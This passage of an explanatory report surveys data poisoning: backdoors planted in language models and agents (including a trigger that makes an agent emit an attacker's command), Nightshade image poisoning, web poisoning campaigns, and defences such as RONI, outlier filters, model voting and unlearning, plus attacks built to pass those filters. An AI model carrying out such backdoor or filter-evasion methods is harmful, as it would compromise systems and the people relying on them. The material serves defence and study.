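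The failed jailbreak fits this explanation, because safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests. A developer who does not know what behavior the attacker planted cannot count on having training data that opposes it. The result for simulated alignment is therefore encouraging for backdoors that cause familiar kinds of harm, but less so for other backdoors.

Unrelated clean training can also weaken a backdoor. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. A jailbreak backdoor planted in Llama 3.1 at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through realistic post-training, so it is unknown whether a backdoor from only 250 documents would survive it. Zhang and colleagues found clear survival only with more than twice as many poisoned tokens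 as those 250 documents contain.

The question matters more for agents, which can run commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) examines backdoors of this kind. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes such an experiment by researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models as agents on clean data, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The largest agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts in which a file path contained a certain word, and never for ordinary requests.

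The 92.7% overstates how often a single attempt would succeed. The researchers let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if at least one attempt produced a bad command. If every attempt had the same chance of doing so, a chance of about 8% would produce that figure. An 8% chance is still a serious risk for an agent that handles thousands of files.

Model size alone is a poor guide to a model's risk. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but in the one by Graf and colleagues they kept less of the bias after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for context extraction.

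### Nightshade: from one concept to the whole model

Poisoning can also make an image generator fail on everyday words. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked models that learn from captioned pictures. For instance, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that it still looked like a dog to people but resembled a cat in the model's internal representation. After training on enough of these pictures, the model drew cats when a user asked for a dog.

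The attack works because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of most concepts. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. When researchers updated Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, with 100,000 clean pictures, adding about 100 altered ones was enough to corrupt a concept. Doing the same with unaltered pictures and wrong captions took up to 1,000 pictures.

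Unlike a trigger, "dog" also appears in clean data, so an attacker needs more poison when there is more clean data about dogs. In a model that the researchers trained from scratch, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. More clean data did not protect the language models against a trigger.

Damage also spread to related concepts the attacker had not targeted. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing, by each concept's distance from the poisoned one in the model's representation of text.

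| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt would therefore not avoid the problem. But the poisoned model did no worse on distant concepts than a clean model, which got up to 8% wrong by the same measure. With 200 poisoned pictures, the average error over all 2,000 concepts was 6.6%, so a general test would barely show that the model could no longer draw dogs.

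The results changed when Shan and colleagues poisoned many concepts at once, with 100 pictures for each. They measured how well the generated pictures matched their prompts (the alignment score) and how much those pictures differed statistically from real ones (FID, lower is better).

| Model | Poisoned pictures per 100 clean ones | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
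| 100 concepts poisoned | 10 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 25 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 50 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| An image generator from 2017 | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, the model did worse than the 2017 generator, even on prompts such as "a person" that no attack had targeted. With 500, its pictures looked like noise. Each attack was an integrity violation, but together they amounted to an availability violation. This could happen without coordination if many people each poisoned the concept they cared about.

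Shan and colleagues suggest that the mismatched pairs damaged the parts of the model that connect words with pictures for every prompt, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

The attack on 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of the data in the update. In the model trained from scratch on a million pictures, similar damage took 500 poisoned concepts, with the poison making up about 5% of the combined data. An attacker who can reach only a tiny share of a developer's new data could corrupt a few concepts but probably not the whole model.

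A model with a single poisoned concept still got that concept wrong 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pictures.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The download count shows demand for the app, but not how many altered pictures ended up in training data.

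### Campaigns to poison the web

Some campaigns publish so many false claims online that the claims can end up in training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tracked articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in the Common Crawl archive. The number of English-language articles rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages but could be a large share of the text on an obscure subject. DFRLab expects the articles to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data. The prediction covers only those subjects, and the article count does not show that any model has changed.

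Other reported successes probably did not involve training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a web page with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain large models that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through a live search. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That also looks like a failure of search. Removing the page from the search results would stop such an error, but a falsehood learned in training would remain in the model.

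According to a January 2026 Futurism report, Poison Fountain has the broader aim of sabotaging AI companies' models by tricking their web crawlers into collecting corrupted data, and its members were said to work for major American AI companies. Website owners take part by adding links that lead crawlers to the data. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the organisers drew on research showing that small amounts of poison can work.

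Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the project's effect on a trained model. Research on small amounts of poisoned data offers the project little support, because the striking results concern triggers and single concepts. To make up even 1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the project would need 100 billion tokens, about 240,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. All of it would have to get past filters, and developers could block a source that kept supplying bad data. The project could more easily plant false answers on a few subjects that hardly anyone else writes about.

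## Testing for both failures and limiting them

Operators of a model that learns from outsiders' data can test each new version before deploying it. The usual test measures average accuracy on items with known answers. It reveals most availability violations, as long as the attacker can't influence the test items, but misses nearly all narrow integrity violations. Operators can also limit the damage in advance by removing suspicious training data or restricting how much any one example can change the model.

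### What average accuracy can show

Suppose a model normally classifies 98% of items correctly, and its operator tests each new version on 1,000 of them. The result varies by chance, with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

where p is the normal accuracy and n is the number of test items. A result of 95% is 3 points below normal, or nearly seven standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Poisoning is only one of the others, since a software error or a new kind of mail could have the same effect.

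This calculation treats the 98% as exact. If the operator measured it on a different 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.82 points, and the same drop is only 3.7 standard errors. Testing the old and new versions on the same items reduces this uncertainty and identifies the items on which their outputs differ.

Smaller drops need much larger test sets. If an operator investigates any result more than three standard errors below normal, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 740 tests, or once in 14 years of weekly retraining. For a 95% chance of noticing a drop from p₀ to p₁, the operator then needs about

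n = [ ( 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.64√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

| Accuracy falls from 98% to | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 670 |
| 97% | 4,900 |
| 97.5% | 18,300 |
| 97.9% | 429,000 |

Flipping the model's prediction for one target lowers accuracy on a 1,000-item test set by 0.1 percentage points, and only if the set includes that target. It would not include the rival's bid, which has not arrived yet. Testing also fails to reveal a backdoor, such as the one in the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues poisoned in 2025, because no test item contains the trigger.

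An operator can look for a targeted attack by testing the most important inputs one by one. A company that expects bids could write a mock bid in each contractor's usual style and check that the new filter delivers each one. An attack focused on one contractor would probably block that contractor's mock bid too, because the mock bid would contain many of the same names and products as the real one. For image classifiers, operators can use the score that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2026 to help choose which inputs to check first. These tests won't find a backdoor unless the operator happens to guess the trigger.

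### Where the test items should come from

Developers often set aside a random part of their collected data for testing. If an attacker has poisoned the collection, the test data is poisoned too. Suppose the attacker has added one mislabelled example for every genuine member of a small group. Half of the group's test items then have the wrong label. A model that reproduces the attacker's labels but gets every genuine member wrong scores 50% on the group, the same as a model that labels every item correctly.

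The test items should therefore come from a source the attacker cannot reach, and people the operator trusts should label them. User reports and antivirus verdicts are unsuitable as labels, because attackers have manipulated both. The operator also has to replace some items regularly, since a test set of old mail gradually stops resembling new mail.

Overall accuracy can rise during an attack, because a dictionary attack makes SpamBayes catch more spam while losing legitimate mail. If four-fifths of a company's mail were spam, the rates Barreno and colleagues measured for the Aspell dictionary would raise overall accuracy from 83% to 92%. An operator who counted missed spam and lost legitimate mail separately would see that the filter was losing a third of legitimate mail.

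Testing each group separately can reveal a subpopulation attack. By the formula above, an operator would need about 110 test records from Black women who had finished high school to notice the group's 15-point drop in the earlier income model. If the group made up 1% of the population, a random sample would have to include 11,000 people to contain that many, so collecting extra records from small groups takes less work. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. With 100 groups and a limit of three standard errors, the chance of at least one false alarm per test is about 13%.

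### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Testing can also show which training data did the damage. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, is a form of data sanitization that tests each new message before the filter learns from it. In the 2008 version by Nelson and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail with known labels.
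2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results.
5. Discard the new message if the average damage is above a set limit.

The training sets are deliberately tiny because one message among 10,000 has no measurable effect, while one among 21 can change how the filter classifies many others. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any limit between these two values would have caught all the attack messages without discarding any ordinary spam.

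Barreno and colleagues later tested a refined version on 1,000 ordinary messages. It used three pairs of training and validation sets, with 100 messages in each set, and measured damage to legitimate mail and to spam separately. To set the limit, it measured the effects of 50 messages known to be harmless, and it rejected any message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than their median. It again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. With no attack, training without the rejected messages reduced the share of legitimate mail accepted from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%.

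RONI is much less effective against the focused attack. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. Even then, the filter accepted only 21% of the targets. A focused attack message uses words from one future email, so it hardly affects how the filter classifies the validation messages, which are about other things. Adding earlier bids from the same contractors to the validation set might help, but the operator would have to foresee what kind of message an attacker wants to block.

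The method is also slow. In the experiments by Barreno and colleagues, it increased training time about a hundredfold, although they had not optimised the code. An organisation with 10,000 new messages a week would have to train 30,000 small filters and classify three million validation messages. That is feasible for SpamBayes, which learns by counting words. If each model took a minute to train on a small sample, training all 30,000 would take one machine about three weeks.

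Barreno and colleagues add that RONI may slow legitimate learning, because the first examples of a new kind of spam can look harmful when the filter has not yet been trained on that kind. An attacker could also try to stay below the limit by splitting a long word list among many messages, since RONI tests each one separately.

### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested a second defence that keeps the poisoned data but changes the filter's score thresholds for labelling a message legitimate, unsure or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If it raised them in a similar way, spam would still score higher than legitimate mail, and new thresholds could separate the two.

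The dynamic threshold defence trains a filter on half of the data and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold t, it then calculates

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

The lower threshold is the score at which g is 0.05, for example when 5 spam messages score below it and 95 legitimate messages score above it. The upper threshold is the score at which g is 0.95. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

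With these thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam at any strength of attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it also labelled nearly all spam unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. The attack had mixed up the scores of spam and legitimate mail too much for any pair of thresholds to separate them.

With this defence, users no longer lose legitimate mail in the spam folder, but they have to sort most of their spam by hand, which is also a loss of service. In the invented mailbox with 400 spam messages in every 1,000, the unsure folder would hold about 400 spam messages as well as some legitimate ones. SpamBayes normally puts 10 to 50 messages there. New thresholds would not be much use against a focused attack, because it raises the score of one legitimate message and leaves the others almost unchanged.

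### Removing outliers, and what the guarantee covers

RONI tests a message's effect on the model. It is much cheaper to check whether an example looks unusual, because that takes no extra training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker could still do to a linear classifier after such a check. They studied two filters, which keep an example x with label y only if

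sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

Here μ_y is the average of the examples with that label, and μ_−y is the average of the other class. The sphere filter removes examples that are too far from their class average in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The limits r_y and s_y determine how much data the filters discard.

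Their guarantee is an approximate limit on the average loss after poisoning. It has the same form as the limit that Suya and colleagues later proved for linear classifiers, but the largest loss of a poisoned example depends on what the filter lets through. Steinhardt and colleagues find the lowest such limit by repeatedly picking the permitted example that the current model gets most wrong and adjusting the model to allow for it. The picked examples form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is close to the true worst case.

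The limit is approximate because it depends on the training set being large enough for losses on training data and new data to be similar, and on the filter not removing clean examples that the model needs. It applies only to learners with a convex loss, which excludes neural networks.

How well the filters work depends on the data and on where the class averages come from:

| Data | Class averages | Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Error before | Error after the strongest attack tried | Certified limit |
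|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | From the poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 40% | – |
| Photographs, dog or fish | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 10% |
| Photographs, dog or fish | From the poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 22% | – |
| Film reviews, good or bad | True | 3 | 12% | 23% | – |

With the true averages, the filters protected the digit and photograph datasets even from a large amount of poison. When the filters calculated the averages from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the averages and tilt the line between them. The slab filter then measured distance in the wrong direction and let in examples that it should have removed. With 5% poison or less, the filters still protected both datasets.

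A real operator does not know the true class averages, but could estimate them from trusted data alone, so that the attacker cannot shift them. This data should not overlap with the trusted data used for testing. Even the true averages did not protect the film reviews. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which reveal little about whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to change an example without moving it far from its class average.

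The guarantee limits average loss, and therefore availability violations, but a model can meet it and still get the rival's bid wrong. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the calculation for comparing defences during design, because it requires clean data that the operator of a system under attack may not have.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

A year later, the same three researchers broke a wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the sphere and slab filters, with averages calculated from the poisoned data, and three others:

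- The loss filter removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly.
- The SVD filter finds the combinations of features that explain most of the data, and removes examples that do not follow them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour.

Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add 3% poison and had to damage the model no matter which filter the defender used.

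Koh and colleagues evaded the last three filters by placing the poisoned examples close together. If six identical examples sit in an empty region, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as normal. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poisoned examples, which lowers their loss. They proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on a standard two-class linear classifier, because copies of two examples, one per class, can produce any model that more varied poison could. Removing exact duplicates would not stop this, since the attacker can make the copies slightly different.

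Clustering does not fool the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison barely moves a class average. For these, the researchers searched for the most harmful examples within the permitted distance. The table gives the error under whichever filter did best against the attack:

| Data | Training examples | Features | Error before | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
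| Film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |
| Photographs, dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

On the Enron data, 3% is only about 124 messages. The attack also needs little computing power. One of the three methods reached a 17% error rate in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while an improved version of the older gradient method took nearly five hours.

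Koh and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker who knows the clean training data, the test items and the defender's training procedure. Their poisoned emails only had to be valid lists of word counts, so a person reading them might notice that they made no sense. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters. Outlier removal is therefore still worth using against careless attackers, and a distance limit is essential because without one a linear model has no protection from extreme examples.

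Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on complicated rules (the λ in the training formula) can make the model more vulnerable, even though it seems like another way to reduce the influence of single examples. They explain that a simpler model is less able to fit the poison as an exception, so it has to change its other predictions instead.

### Robust statistics and trimmed losses

Some learning methods keep suspicious data but limit how far it can move the model. ANTIDOTE, the modified backbone detector mentioned earlier, is an example. According to Huang and colleagues, it replaces the variance, which a few large bursts of chaff can greatly increase, with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the measurements from their own median.

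In the three-link example, link 1 had a standard deviation of 10 and link 2 a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker adds 50 units of chaff to link 2 in a tenth of the time intervals, its standard deviation rises to about 15, so the original detector would treat link 2 as the main direction of normal traffic. The MAD of link 2 rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, still well below link 1's 6.7, so ANTIDOTE would still choose link 1. To make ANTIDOTE choose link 2, the attacker would have to send chaff in nearly half of the intervals, which would be much easier to notice.

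ANTIDOTE also calculates its alarm threshold using a method that extreme values influence less. Huang and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisoned data. It protects against an integrity violation, since the chaff was meant to hide one flood. On clean, bell-shaped data, however, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many measurements as the standard deviation for the same precision.

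Loss trimming applies a similar idea to classifiers. The learner trains a model, drops the examples with the highest losses, and trains again. Koh and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on the Enron data, and it reduced the damage by a few percentage points, partly because rounding the poison to whole word counts had accidentally made some of the poisoned examples fit the model badly.

Trimming can make poisoning worse, as the nearest-average classifier from earlier shows. Ten poisoned examples at −43 with the label A had reversed its two sides, so it classified the poison correctly and every genuine A example wrongly. Dropping the worst-fitting 5% of the 210 examples would remove ten genuine A examples and no poison, moving the average of A from −3 to about −3.5. If the losses came from a model trained on trusted data instead, the ten poisoned examples would have the highest losses,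 and trimming would remove exactly those.

Trimming can limit an availability violation if the poison fits badly, but it doesn't guarantee the correct output for any particular input. It can also harm small groups. If 1% of genuine mail is unusual enough to fit badly, a learner that drops the worst-fitting 5% of its data may drop all of that mail and then misclassify similar mail in future.

### Voting among separately trained models

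*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a practical defence for neural networks based on a vote among many models. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one model based only on the example's content, so a poisoned example can change only one vote. Two years later, Hanneke and colleagues used a similar vote to prove their limit on targeted poisoning.

Suppose 11 models vote on the rival's bid, and eight call it legitimate and three call it spam. Two poisoned messages can change at most two votes, which leaves a majority of 6 to 5 for delivering it. A third could make it 5 to 6. In general, the result is safe from

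⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2 ⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties would go to the runner-up, it counts as having one extra vote. Changing an existing example counts as two, because it removes one version and adds another that may belong to a different part.

This guarantee does not depend on the attack or the data. It covers removing poisoned messages as well as adding them, so it is useful even after an attack the operator knows nothing about. If the training data already contain two poisoned messages, a vote of 8 to 3 means that removing them would not have changed the verdict. The operator can therefore send inputs with close votes to a person to check.

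Levine and Feizi measured how much this reduces accuracy. "Tolerance" in the table is the number of training examples that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
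| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the defence reduces accuracy only slightly and tolerates 0.85% poison. Photographs are harder to learn. With 50 models, the vote is right only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 in earlier experiments, although part of that gap is because the ResNet-18 is a better type of network. In return, the defence tolerates nine poisoned photographs out of 50,000, or 0.018%. Adding more models lowers that tolerance, because each model then has too little data to learn from.

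The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89% of the photographs correctly and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Voting limits integrity violations because the guarantee holds for each input separately, even if the attacker chooses new poison for each input. It also loosely limits availability violations. With nine poisoned photographs, no attack could push accuracy below 50%. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data.

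*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. The most useful improvement would then be developing models that need fewer examples.

Voting is poorly suited to large language models. The number of poisoned documents it can tolerate is never more than half the number of models, so guaranteeing an answer against the 250 used in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would take at least 500 separately trained models, each trained on average on no more than a five-hundredth of the text.

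### Which check covers which failure

The results for data sanitization and voting date from 2008 to 2020 and come from small models, so the percentages are a rough guide at best for current systems. The table includes evaluations from 2025 and 2026 where they are relevant to a check. The operator can combine most of these methods but still needs a plan to clean up a model already in use.

| Check or limit | Availability violation | Integrity violation | Cost or condition |
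|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on 1,000 trusted items | Detects a drop of 3 points | Misses single targets and backdoors, as with the Pythia model in 2025 | Trusted people must label the items |
| Results by type of error and by group | Reveals lost mail that better spam detection hides | Can reveal a failing group, but not a single target | About 110 items for a 15-point drop in a group |
| Tests of chosen inputs | Adds little | Can reveal failures on those inputs; the 2026 score by Xu and colleagues helps choose them | Cannot cover an unknown trigger |
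| RONI | Caught every dictionary message | Caught 7% to 25% of focused attack messages | About 100 times the training time; 2 points less legitimate mail accepted |
| Dynamic thresholds | Spared legitimate mail, but nearly all spam became unsure | Unlikely to help | Users sort spam by hand |
| Outlier removal | Works on some data, but error on Enron still rose from 3% to 24% | No guarantee for a single input | Needs trusted class averages; discards unusual genuine data |
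| Trimmed losses | Reduced the damage on Enron by a few points | No guarantee for a single input | Can discard genuine data and keep the poison |
| Robust statistics (ANTIDOTE) | Limits the pull of extreme values | Makes it harder to hide a flood with chaff | Needs more data for the same precision |
| Voting among separate models | Guarantees a minimum accuracy, but a low one | Guarantees individual answers, including those with a trigger | 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with 50 models |
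| Rewriting web text before training | Would probably remove gibberish | In 2026 tests by Graf and colleagues, removed the signal from gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false or biased claims | A language model must process all the text |

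## Restoring a model after the attack has ended

A model can go on making the errors an attacker wanted for months after the last poisoned example arrives. The part of the effect that remains is the attack's persistence, and it has four causes:

- Stored poison: the attack examples stay in the training data, and each retraining uses them again.
- Changed parameters: a trained model keeps what it learned from the poison even if the operator deletes the examples.
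- Tainted later data: the damaged model may select or label the training data for its successor.
- Lost users: people who have switched the system off do not benefit from its repair.

An operator usually has to fix both the model and the stored training data. If the operator reinstates a clean model but leaves the poisoned data in storage, the next retraining will damage the model again.

### How long poison stays in the data

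Suppose a filter receives 1,000 ordinary messages a week, half of them spam, and retrains every week. In week 10 an attacker sends it 100 additional messages, which it correctly learns as spam. If the filter trains on the last four weeks of mail, the attack messages make up 2.4% of the training data for four weeks and then disappear. If it keeps all its mail, they make up 1% in week 10 and still 0.2% in week 52.

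The table tracks the SpamBayes score of one rare word, where 0 suggests legitimate mail and 1 suggests spam. The word occurs in every attack message, in 0.4% of legitimate mail and in no other spam.

| Week | Poison, four-week window | Word score | Poison, all data kept | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.92 | 1.0% | 0.83 |
| 13 | 2.4% | 0.92 | 0.8% | 0.79 |
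| 14 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.7% | 0.78 |
| 26 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| 52 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.49 |

The short window makes the attack stronger but ends it in week 14. If all the data is kept, the word counts as evidence of spam until about week 33. SpamBayes then ignores the word because its score is close to 0.5. Only from about week 75 does the word count as evidence of legitimate mail again. A poison share of 0.2% can therefore still affect the filter.

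A short window also has a drawback when there is no attack, because the filter loses its data on words that customers use only once or twice a year. It offers no lasting advantage against repeated attacks. If 100 attack messages arrive every four weeks, the poison share approaches 2.4% under either policy.

### Detectors that discard old data

The trade-off can be calculated exactly for a simple anomaly detector that stores the average of its training data, called the centroid. The detector raises an alarm for any input further than a fixed radius r from the centroid, so the region it treats as normal is a sphere, or a hypersphere if the data have more than three features. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many examples an attacker needs to move this region until it covers a planned attack.

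The detector learns only from examples that it accepts. The attacker therefore does best to place each one at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the planned attack. If the detector starts with n examples and never discards any, each new one moves the centroid less than the one before. After i attack examples, the shift D, measured in radii, is at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) examples, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector always holds exactly n examples, each new one moves the centroid by the same amount, and the attacker needs only nD. For n = 1,000, this gives:

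| Shift needed (radii) | Attack examples, all data kept | Attack examples, memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all data gives strong protection only against attacks that look very different from normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of attack on web servers, and even the most distant lay only 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At that distance, keeping all data increases the effort an attacker needs by less than a tenth.

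Keeping all past training data slows recovery. Suppose that the attack stops and the detector accepts the clean data that follows. A detector that stores n examples and discards the oldest each time it adds a new one has lost all the poison after n clean examples. A detector that keeps everything must double its stored data to halve the shift, and must grow it to 20 times its original size to reduce the shift to 5%.

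Changing which example the detector discards does not solve the problem. In simulations, the attacker still made linear progress when the detector discarded the example most similar to the new arrival, a rule that seems safer because it keeps the stored data varied. With many features, the attacker progressed faster than under the simpler rules.

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works much better. Genuine examples keep pulling the centroid back, and the pull grows with the distance. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the examples, the expected shift never exceeds

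ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. With a 5% share, that is 0.053 radii, too little for any of the 20 attacks, which required shares of 5.5% to 15%. For one that needed 15.2% in theory, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. The formula assumes that the detector goes on learning from all the genuine traffic, which a damaged detector may not do.

### When the damaged model shapes its next training data

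If the sphere moves far enough, some genuine traffic falls outside it. The detector rejects that traffic as anomalous and does not learn from it, which leaves less genuine data to pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov propose breaking this loop with a limit on false alarms. When the detector exceeds the limit, it reloads an earlier safe state and stops learning. To measure the false alarm rate reliably, they suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it.

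A spam filter that trains on its own verdicts has a similar problem. After the Usenet dictionary attack on small inboxes, SpamBayes marked 24% of legitimate mail as spam. At that rate, the filter in the weekly example would label 120 of its 500 legitimate messages as spam the following week, more than the 100 messages the attacker sent. After four weeks the attack messages would have left the window, but mislabelled legitimate mail would have replaced them, so deleting the attack messages alone would not repair the filter.

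User corrections may not stop the loop. Huang and colleagues point out that people notice spam among their normal mail and may correct its label, but are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. Missed spam therefore tends to get corrected, while legitimate messages marked as spam can go into the next training set with the wrong label.

Nelson and colleagues expect some users to switch the filter off, and those users will no longer supply corrections. Good test results would not reveal this loss, so the operator should also track how many people use the filter.

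Model collapse is a similar loop that needs no attacker. It can occur when developers repeatedly train generative models on text or images that earlier models produced. Each generation learns from data with fewer rare patterns than the last, so its output becomes less varied. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish it from poisoning because it arises from accumulated errors rather than malicious examples and mainly affects generative models. They report that keeping enough real data in every round helps prevent collapse. After poisoning, this helps only if the real data is clean.

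### Rolling back or retraining from scratch

The quickest repair is to roll back to a model saved before the attack. In the weekly example, the operator would restore the filter from week 9. It would not have been trained on kinds of mail that have appeared since, but it would work immediately.

To roll back safely, the operator needs to know when the attack began. A sudden loss of legitimate mail gives a fairly precise date, but a Boiling Frog attack has no obvious start, and a company may not learn about a blocked bid for months. If the operator keeps only the last eight weekly models and discovers the attack ten weeks after it began, none of the saved models is clean.

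Retraining from scratch without the poison is more thorough. It completely removes the poison's effect on the parameters if the operator has found all the poison and any data that the damaged model mislabelled. Retraining is quick for a filter that counts words, but for a large language model it could mean repeating months of work.

If a system combines separately trained models by vote, as Levine and Feizi's does, only the models trained on poisoned examples need retraining. This saves little if the poisoned examples are spread across many of the models. With 50 models and 100 poisoned examples assigned at random, about 43 models would need retraining.

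### Further training and unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. The aim is to get the same result as retraining with much less computing. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight methods, including simply continuing to train on the clean data. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

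To cause broad damage, they poisoned ResNet-18 with gradient canceling, the attack by Lu and colleagues that steers training towards a bad model chosen in advance. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each of several repairs. Unless stated otherwise, each repair used ten passes over the data, compared with 100 in the original training.

| | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
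| Poisoned model | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further clean training, two passes | 83.7% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
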